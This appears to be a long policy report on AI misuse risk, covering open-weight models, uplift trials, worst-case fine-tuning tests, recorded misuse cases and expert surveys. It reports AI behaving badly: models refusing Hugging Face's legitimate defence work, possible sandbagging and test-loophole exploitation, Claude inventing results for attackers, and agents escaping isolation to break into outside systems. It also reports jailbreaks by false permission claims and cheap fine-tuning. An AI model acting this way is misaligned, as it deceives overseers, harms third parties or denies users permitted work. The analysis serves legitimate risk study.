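Customers can also retrain, or fine-tune, some closed models through the developer's service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, compromised its safeguards. Gomes concludes that restricting open weights does not fix the more basic weakness, because the same attack works wherever a developer offers fine-tuning.

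The experiment used an old model and did not account for how a developer could respond. OpenAI could inspect the examples that a customer submitted, delete the altered model and stop offering fine-tuning altogether. The customer never had a copy of the weights, whereas someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model keeps the altered version whatever the developer does.

Repeated attempts also leave a record on a closed service. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries means a chance of about 7% per try. Someone who needed answers to ten forbidden questions would then make about 150 attempts on average, including about 140 failures that the developer could detect. An attacker who found one method that worked for every question would leave far fewer traces, but the developer could block that method after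 discovering it.

The biggest remaining difference between closed and open-weight models is how much skill an attacker needs. Getting around the safeguards of a leading closed model still takes some ability or persistence, and a method that works today may fail next month. With an open-weight model, one skilled person can remove the safeguards and publish the result for people who could not do it themselves.

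A closed model has these advantages only while its developer keeps the weights secure. A stolen model might even be easier to misuse than an openly released one if its developer had relied on safeguards outside the model instead of filtering the training data.

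## Experiments on how much AI helps an attacker

An attacker who has removed a model's refusals can get it to answer any question, but the answers may not help him much. Uplift is how much an AI improves a person's ability to cause harm, compared with having no AI. Researchers estimate it by running randomised trials with people, testing a model on its own, and testing a model they have first trained for harm.

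In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to work with or without AI, then compare how well the two groups do. This makes the groups alike on average, so a large difference is probably due to the AI. Only a trial measures uplift directly, but trials are slow and expensive, and participants have to work on harmless substitutes for a weapon.

Giving a model exam questions or computer tasks, and repeating them whenever a new model comes out, is much cheaper than running experiments with people. These tests measure what the model can do, but not whether a beginner could make use of it. That limitation matters less in hacking, where a model can carry out much of an attack itself.

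Ordinary tests use the model as its developer made it, but an attacker can retrain an open-weight model. In a worst-case test, the developer removes the model's refusals and teaches it dangerous skills before testing it. This estimates the most help an attacker could get from the model, provided the developer tries at least as hard as the attacker would.

### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks. Together the tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences.

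All participants could use the internet, but the researchers blocked chatbots for 76 of them. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to choose. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

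Hong and colleagues' main measure, chosen before the trial, was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three.

Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. With numbers this small, a trial can easily miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and both groups did far worse. They calculate that, given the success rate they saw without AI, a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

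They therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of beginners would complete some task using only the internet, about 14% would complete it with AI, with an interval from 7%, which would mean that AI lowered their chances, to 26%. An effect much larger than the top of this range is unlikely, at least for these models and similar tasks. But the results are consistent both with AI making no difference and with AI doubling a beginner's chance of success.

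Some results suggest that the models helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, and they finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group had completed the step. A person who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, so the completion rates may understate how much AI could help an attacker with more time.

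The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to recognise a bad answer or think of the right follow-up question. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. Over the weeks, the AI group became less confident in the models, while the group without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

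A trial published in March 2026 by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities found a much larger effect. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, beginners with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as beginners with only internet search. Hong's participants also had two of those models, o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the difference probably comes from the kind of task rather than from better AI. A person can copy a correct answer from a screen but has to learn how to keep cells alive.

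Both trials used models from 2025. Hong and colleagues say that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, one of the main weaknesses in their trial. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

### Exam scores in biology

The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the best-known biology tests, has 322 questions about problems that arise in virology laboratories. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that the leading models score about 52%, compared with about 22% for human experts. These scores do not show that a leading model can give its user an expert's ability in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their scores on this test, and nearly all of their participants still failed to complete the core tasks.

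A low score can also understate a model's ability. Results dipped in an uplift trial for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that the model may have recognised the trial and performed below its ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models have also become more likely to exploit loopholes in tests, which could raise a score without any gain in ability.

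Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners trying to develop biological weapons. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Exam questions do not seem to show even that a system is dangerous, because a high score shows only that a model has knowledge, which a beginner might not be able to use to hurt anyone.

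### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least $1 million to spend on computing, who could retrain the model but could not build one like it from scratch. The researchers reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero while largely preserving its general ability, then trained it further in biology and hacking.

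The main comparison was with o3, OpenAI's closed model. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It outscored human experts on written questions about biological threats but fell well short of them at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. On further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that people could already download.

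OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of biological risk, at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known threats, so the comparison was reassuring. But o3 was not the company's most capable product. OpenAI had begun treating its newer ChatGPT Agent as High in biology the month before.

Training the model for harm made little difference to its hacking ability. The retrained model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, though the difference could be due to chance, and it still did worse than o3. Neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The retrained model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public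 code for flaws at home could make that many attempts, but someone trying to break into a live network undetected probably could not.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and OpenAI released it. The company was judging its own product, though the paper describes ways its conclusion could be wrong. The researchers had little training data for some skills and used fairly simple tools, so a resourceful attacker might get more out of the model. But they did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so gpt-oss looked more dangerous relative to them than it was.

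Any worst-case test also goes out of date. In August 2025, the biggest obstacle to hacking with AI was that models handled long tasks badly, and developers have since improved their performance on such tasks for ordinary commercial reasons. An attacker can also connect an old model to tools that did not exist when its developer tested it.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developer of a model called Beam compared it with 12 open models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and classed its effect on biological, chemical, hacking and loss-of-control risks as "Limited". This comparison becomes less reassuring as the rival models improve. The developer also used three of the 12 models to grade some of the biology answers, and they may have favoured answers like their own.

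### Tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI found the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish testing it on hacking, so the hacking comparison between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.7 must be incomplete.

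Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that the most capable model is not necessarily the riskiest. A criminal may well prefer a somewhat weaker model that does everything he asks to a stronger one that keeps refusing. CAISI's assessment partly supports SaferAI's finding. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but not that it blocked none.

GLM-5.2 was better at short tasks than at long attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* tested a copy running on the company's own machines with contained technical problems, simulated multi-stage attacks, and searches for flaws in real software. The model did best on the contained problems, solving three that required it to combine several steps and change its approach when the first one failed.

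In July 2026, the British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Their joint preliminary assessment (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) used ExploitBench and a simulated network attack called "The Last Ones". ExploitBench measures how far a model gets with each of 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. The table also includes the leading American models' ExploitBench score as The Decoder reports it.

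| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 32% | 76% |
| Browser flaws turned into an attack that gives full control | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Simulated attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two models |

GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking a month earlier, had reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3's average of step 17 is not quite half of the attack by difficulty, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed points out. That average also includes the one run in which Kimi K3 finished. If it covers the same ten attempts, the other nine averaged about step 15.

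One success in ten attempts is too few to establish how reliable the model is. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on this network runs from below 1% to about 45%. But even an unreliable model could be useful to a criminal who doesn't care which company he robs. If it succeeded 10% of the time and he tried it on 20 similar networks, he would have an 88% chance of breaking into at least one.

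The institutes switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability. The right-hand column therefore shows what a thief might be able to do with a stolen model, rather than what a paying customer could do. The institutes didn't have to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Kimi K3's failure to gain full control of the browser was reassuring for only about two months. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build complete working attacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, but CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 extremely capable at hacking for an open-weight model.

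### From a passed test to a real attack

Each kind of test leaves out some of the difficulties that a real attacker would face, and some of the advantages he might have.

| Kind of test | Why it may understate the danger | Why it may overstate the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial with beginners | Better models appear before the results do, and participants have little time | The researchers provide the laboratory and materials |
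| Exam questions in biology | The model may refuse or hold back | Nobody has to carry out the answers |
| Worst-case training | Attackers may later find better data and tools | Few attackers have the assumed skill and money |
| Simulated network attack | The model works without a skilled human partner | Nobody defends the network, and the model starts inside it |

Obtaining materials is a serious obstacle in biology, but Hong's participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and chose from supplies that included ready-made pieces of DNA. They also did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. A terrorist would have to set up a laboratory, buy everything without alerting a supplier, and make each stage work with the next. A model might advise him on all of this, but it cannot supply controlled materials. The trial was harder than real life in other respects, because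 participants could not study between sessions or ask an experienced friend for help.

Defenders make a similar difference in hacking, but "The Last Ones" has none. If each of its 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone who would stop the attack, even a model that made no mistakes would finish only 19% of the time. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks once someone has given it a way in. That is still worrying for a small clinic with no security staff and an old server.

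Tests of attacking ability also leave out what defenders can do with the same model. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that tools that stop one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos thinks this is overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

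The attacker's own competence may matter most. A trained biologist could spot many of the errors that misled Hong's beginners, and might therefore gain more from the same model. But she could also do more without it, so her uplift might be smaller even though she would be much more dangerous. A trial with beginners is weak evidence of how much AI would help her or a state weapons programme. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

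Developers often fail to specify which attacker they have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* compares the safety policies of 12 companies. One of them, Magic, described a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others referred only to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" people, and some did not describe an attacker at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no descriptions, although they cannot withdraw a released model if they misjudged the likely attacker.

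An experiment's result can depend heavily on the attacker it assumes. If a model has a 1% chance of success at each independent attempt, an attacker who makes five attempts has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes a hundred has a 63% chance. A developer that allows only five attempts in its tests could truthfully report that the model almost always fails, even though a patient attacker could download it and succeed within a day.

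## Recorded cases of misuse

Recorded cases give some idea of what attackers have already done with AI. Most of the detailed records come from Anthropic, which investigates misuse of its Claude models and publishes some of its findings.

### Spies and criminals

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group, which it labelled GTG-1002, using its programming tool Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic published no technical evidence that would let outsiders check this.

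The operators chose the targets and then had teams of Claude agents look for weaknesses, break in, and sort the stolen data by its value to a spy. They got Claude to comply by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its plan and approving the attack.

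Only a handful of the break-ins succeeded. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting stolen passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. The operators relied mostly on existing open-source hacking tools, so Claude mainly contributed labour. A well-staffed spy agency could probably have done the same with more people or more time.

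A lone hacker in Ethiopia seems to have gained more because he started with much less skill. In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren describes an investigation by the security research group OALABS into a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. OALABS had received a copy of his working files from a hacked computer he was using to launch attacks. He had also edited his CV on that computer, which revealed his full name.

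His instructions were often vague, and Claude worked out most of the method. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he got what he wanted by rewording the request and insisting he had permission. Uren thinks he could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, which he could run on his own machine. This case is good evidence that AI can supply skill a hacker lacks. However, it concerns one man, and nobody knows how many of the 14 companies he could have entered with ordinary tools.

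Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows four of the hacking cases.

| Who | What they wanted | What Claude did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies whom Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group | Military and diplomatic secrets, especially about Ukraine and drones | Helped to steal and sort data, and rebuilt the group's malicious programs when security software detected them | They targeted more than 20 organisations and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts |
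| A Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates | Intelligence on foreign governments, and unknown software flaws | Searched for flaws around the clock | They targeted about 50 organisations and found more than a dozen possible flaws in one month |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Ransom money | Did nearly all the work in one large theft | They took data belonging to about 200 organisations from a single software supplier |
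| A lone French-speaking activist | Data from European political parties, media and think tanks | Helped to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw | He or she broke into at least four websites that way, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform |

Anthropic concludes that people no longer need to be highly skilled to carry out sophisticated attacks. The cases of the activist and the students support this better than that of the Russian spies, who could already do such work and mainly became faster with AI. In every case, the account of what the attackers could have done without AI is Anthropic's own estimate, because a criminal investigation cannot observe the same attackers working without it.

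Some criminals also tried to capture AI systems. A Russian-speaking thief who had previously robbed hotel-booking platforms attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, looking for a way to use a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. More than a dozen approaches failed, but the thief stole an AI supplier's access keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, and used them to carry out further attacks at the supplier's expense. The activist in the table ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. As with the leaked access to Mythos, the developer can cut off someone who has only a stolen key.

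### Terrorists

It is often harder to tell how much AI contributed to a terrorist attack. Tech Against Terrorism, which tested models with terrorist requests, also tracks real incidents. By July 2026 it had documented more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths.

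That link doesn't mean AI caused the deaths. If a man asked a chatbot when a market opened and then killed ten people there, this kind of count could link all ten deaths to AI, even though he could have found the opening time on the market's website. The total also mixes terrorism with mass violence, which may have no political motive.

The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) gives three examples of how broadly people use the idea of AI assistance:

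- A man who killed 14 people in New Orleans had used Meta's AI-enabled smart glasses to prepare and carry out the attack.
- A man who set off an explosive device in a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas had used ChatGPT in his preparations. He shot himself before the device exploded.
- A teenager in Israel consulted ChatGPT before he tried to stab a border policeman.

The glasses may have mattered only as a hidden camera. If Tech Against Terrorism's tracker includes the New Orleans attack, that case accounts for up to a fifth of the linked deaths. The teenager had little need for a chatbot to attack someone with a blade. To demonstrate uplift, an investigator would have to show that the AI made the attack more likely or more deadly. Experts told the German broadcaster DW that would-be terrorists can find information about bombs and 3D-printed guns online without AI.

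The most detailed evidence about a terrorist organisation comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge. ADF Magazine reports that she interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram and its rival faction ISWAP in Nigeria, including mid-level commanders and technical specialists. They told her that AI had helped to plan attacks, fix weapons and design explosive devices. MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek among the systems they used.

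The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that both factions had set up AI units. ISWAP also used AI to learn how to jump motorcycles over the trenches around army bases, a stunt copied from a film, and eighteen fighters died in training.

Juelich argues that people have seriously underestimated how much terrorist groups use AI. Her interviewees recalled events from 2024 or earlier, when models were much weaker, and former fighters may exaggerate or misremember. Yet an organisation that trains its members to use AI can share what works and keep trying more easily than a lone attacker can. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* forecasts a cumulative rather than revolutionary effect on terrorism. That fits Juelich's account, which describes the groups' use of AI as conventional. Some former members also told her that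 their group had considered weapons that could cause mass casualties.

### Research that could support biological weapons

Anthropic's 2026 report also includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before.

| Research | What Claude contributed | How safeguards affected it |
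|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Editing of research documents after Anthropic's initial ban | Filters blocked the original grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis | Filters limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Studying how viruses related to smallpox evade immunity | A complete grant application in about an hour | Filters allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
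| Designing drugs based on animal venoms | A catalogue of toxins and software for optimising them | Filters mostly allowed it |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Computational research and progress reports | Filters mostly allowed it |

All five of these cases involved working scientists. None shows anyone making a weapon, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. The same research could lead to vaccines or medicines. Anthropic became suspicious because of a combination of dangerous subjects, links to military or state institutions, and attempts to hide who was using Claude. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its suspicions.

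The users had all got around Anthropic's ban on access from their countries. In the chikungunya case, they were customers of a platform that served dozens of biologists. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but its operator returned within days and changed the software to redirect to more permissive models any biology requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of that code because the operator described the job as fixing excessive refusals.

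Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity by users connected with hostile states. It found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic's cases show that state-linked scientists will go to considerable trouble to use leading American models, though the company says the cases do not show that Claude is about to enable a biological attack.

### What Aum Shinrikyo could not do

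The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows what a rich and determined group could achieve without AI. In the early 1990s it had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and assets estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. It tried for years to make biological weapons, and released what it believed were botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo. Investigators know of nobody who fell ill with either disease. The anthrax came from a strain used in animal vaccines, which is almost harmless to people.

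The cult had more success with chemistry. It made the nerve agent sarin and used it to kill eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Thousands of passengers needed treatment. The subway attack could have been much worse, but the sarin was impure because the cult had made it hurriedly, fearing a police raid. The cult also built an expensive factory to make sarin by the tonne, but it never worked properly.

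AI could have removed some of these obstacles. The cult's biologists could have learned from a model that a vaccine strain would not do what they wanted. It could also have helped them understand why experiments failed, which matters to a secretive group that can't ask outside specialists. A similar group today might need to recruit fewer experts.

But after learning that a strain was harmless, the cult would still have had to obtain a dangerous one, and it would have needed materials and time without police interference. Asking a closed model could even have drawn more attention to the cult if the developer had been monitoring for such questions. The cult could have avoided that risk by running an open-weight model privately.

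How much AI could have helped Aum also depends on the type of weapon. Its chemists could already make sarin that killed people, so AI might mainly have helped them make more of it, faster and with fewer accidents. Its biologists were much further from a working weapon, and advice alone would probably not have been enough.

### Military users and open-weight models

Anthropic found that a group in northern Yemen had used Claude in place of human programmers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that it could keep using without Claude.

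There is less evidence about military use of open-weight models. One example became public when its developers published a 2024 paper on ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool they had built on one of Meta's early Llama models. The team included researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences, a research institute of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). The paper showed that a military institute could adapt a downloaded model, but not that any soldier had used ChatBIT in an operation.

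Another user whom Anthropic links to the same academy built software, with Claude's help, for choosing which radars, missile sites and command posts to jam or attack. The user changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan and connected the software to a second model on a private network. Anthropic does not name the second model and could see only the part of the project that involved Claude.

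A group of freelancers in Russia also combined closed and local models. They used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones, and planned to have a small language model on each drone decide when to attack, observe or return. They tested their code in simulation and on real circuit boards. A model that runs on a drone can work without an internet connection, so the model's developer cannot block an order or see how the model is being used.

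Some other military users were using Claude when they thought they were using Chinese models. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers as training data. One Moonshot customer, probably affiliated with the PLA, asked whether a person under surveillance in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek passed on requests from someone handling data for a Russian defence agency. Both companies publish model weights, but these customers were using their online services. Anthropic learned of these customers only because their requests reached Claude.

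### Why most known cases involve closed models

Developers can monitor the models they host, but not copies that other people run privately. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that such monitoring partly enabled Anthropic to disclose the biological cases.

Suppose 100 attackers use closed models and 200 run open-weight models privately. If developers catch 30% of the first group and the police discover 2% of the second, the public will hear about 30 cases involving closed models and only four involving open-weight ones. Open-weight models would look much safer even though twice as many attackers were using them. The large number of known cases involving Claude and ChatGPT is therefore no evidence that open-weight models are safer.

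The missing cases don't show that open-weight models are widely misused either. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", but the listings don't show how people use them. Many attackers also prefer closed models, since they steal API keys and create false accounts to use Claude when they could download an open-weight model for free.

The platform in the chikungunya case sent ordinary requests to Claude and the most sensitive ones elsewhere. If other attackers do the same, Anthropic may see most of a project without seeing its most dangerous part.

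Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish, and it says it picked notable and novel ones, so they are not typical of misuse on its service. The company also benefits commercially when people see that it can monitor its models. It found no malicious use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation, and cites their stronger safeguards. The safeguards may well have worked, but users who successfully hid their purpose would not appear in Anthropic's count.

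Evidence from outside the AI companies can fill some of the gaps. OALABS identified the Ethiopian hacker from files on a hacked computer, and Juelich learned about Boko Haram by interviewing people who had left it. Both methods would work equally well if the attackers had used open-weight models, but they depend on luck or years of work and usually produce results long after the event.

### Break-ins by AI agents

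In several incidents in 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems although nobody had told them to attack those targets. The largest happened in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring worked.

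Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed similar failures. Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

These incidents are closer to loss of control than to misuse, because the companies did not intend the break-ins. In the GTG-1002 campaign, by contrast, people picked the targets and approved each major step. The break-ins still matter for misuse, because someone who captured the agents could presumably order them to break into a technology company again.

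Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but according to CBS News, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable blocked the work because they misclassified it as an attempted attack. The company used open-weight models instead, including GLM-5.2. In a letter that month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

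Uren argues that a model cannot distinguish security work from crime without knowing what the user intends. The hacker in Addis Ababa got help from Opus 4.5 by lying about having permission, and Claude refused to help Hugging Face even though the company was telling the truth. The developer of a closed model could have solved Hugging Face's problem by giving known security teams a less restricted version, but only if it had arranged this before the attack.

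## Surveys and forecasts by experts

Recorded cases cannot show how likely a much worse attack is, so researchers have tried to estimate this by asking experts. These efforts began long before anyone had built an AI system that a terrorist would want.

### The AGI-09 survey

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in Washington in March 2009 about when human-level AI would arrive and what it would do. Participants estimated the chance of a bad outcome for humanity in each of three scenarios, in which the first AGI able to pass as human in conversation came from an open-source project, the US military or a for-profit company.

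The respondents' answers varied widely. Four people put the chance above 60% no matter who built the AGI. Only four gave the same estimate for all three builders, so most thought it mattered who built AGI first. Several worried more about the AGI itself, while others worried more that the people controlling it would misuse it.

These 21 people were not a random sample of AGI researchers. They had chosen to attend a conference for people trying to build AGI, and AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* suggests that such people were probably unusually optimistic about how soon it would arrive. Six of them were PhD students and one was a patent attorney. Ben Goertzel, one of OpenCog's builders, helped run the survey. Even if the sample had been random, four pessimists out of 21 would be consistent with anything from 5% to 42% of the field being equally pessimistic.

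The question also combined misuse with loss of control. Someone who gave the open-source project a 50% chance of ending badly might have feared terrorists copying the code, or an AGI that nobody could stop. The survey is good evidence that AGI researchers already had both fears in 2009, but it doesn't show which fear was more common or better founded. Its three types of builder also don't match today's developers well, since companies such as Z.ai both seek a profit and publish their models' weights.

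### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, runs much larger surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The latest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, contains answers from December 2024 but came out only in September 2026.

Respondents rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, about 70% thought that dangerous groups getting powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 73% in 2023. Only 46% and 43% thought the same of two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals.

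These answers suggest that misuse worries more AI researchers than loss of control does. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys, notes that the answers don't show whether a scenario concerned respondents because it was likely or because it would be disastrous. The top concern in the latest edition, at 83%, was AI making it easy to spread false information. Few people would consider a fake video worse than an engineered plague, so respondents were probably thinking partly about likelihood.

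The scenarios also differed in severity. In the one about dangerous groups, the groups only had to make powerful tools, while one of those about AI goals required a catastrophe. A researcher who expected criminals to write better malware with AI could call the dangerous-groups scenario very concerning without expecting many deaths. That scenario also doesn't specify how the groups get the AI, so it covers both a customer who lies to a closed model and a thief with stolen weights.

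AI Impacts also asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, but the answers cannot provide an estimate for misuse. It asked some respondents about future AI advances in general, and others only about humans being unable to control advanced AI. Subtracting the second probability from the first should leave the risk from other causes, including misuse. In 2023, however, a larger share of respondents put the chance at 10% or more when asked only about loss of control (51%) than when asked the general question (47%). The difference could be chance, or the mention of losing control may have made the danger easier to imagine.

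In the latest edition, the median answer to the general question was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Across all versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. These answers could also cover a dictator using AI to permanently disempower everyone else, so they are a poor measure of loss of control alone.

Portfolio mentions another study, which asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. The two results don't contradict each other, because someone can consider extinction a 10% risk and still worry more about losing a job. But the 3% suggests that people who agree with a listed concern may not consider it their main one.

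Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded. Grace and colleagues checked whether the people who answered in 2023 differed from those who did not, and found no large effect. They had paid respondents and revealed little about the subject in advance, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. However, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the latest edition because those companies now publish less. The answers also predate most of the hacking cases and all of the 2026 models.

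People who know how to build AI do not necessarily know how others might misuse it. Only about 10% of the respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Even fewer experts are likely to be familiar with the practical obstacles to misuse, such as the difficulty of growing a virus.

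### A comparison of 24 risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to compare 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts expected that, if organisations and governments carried on as they were, the most severe harm would come from five sources: dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

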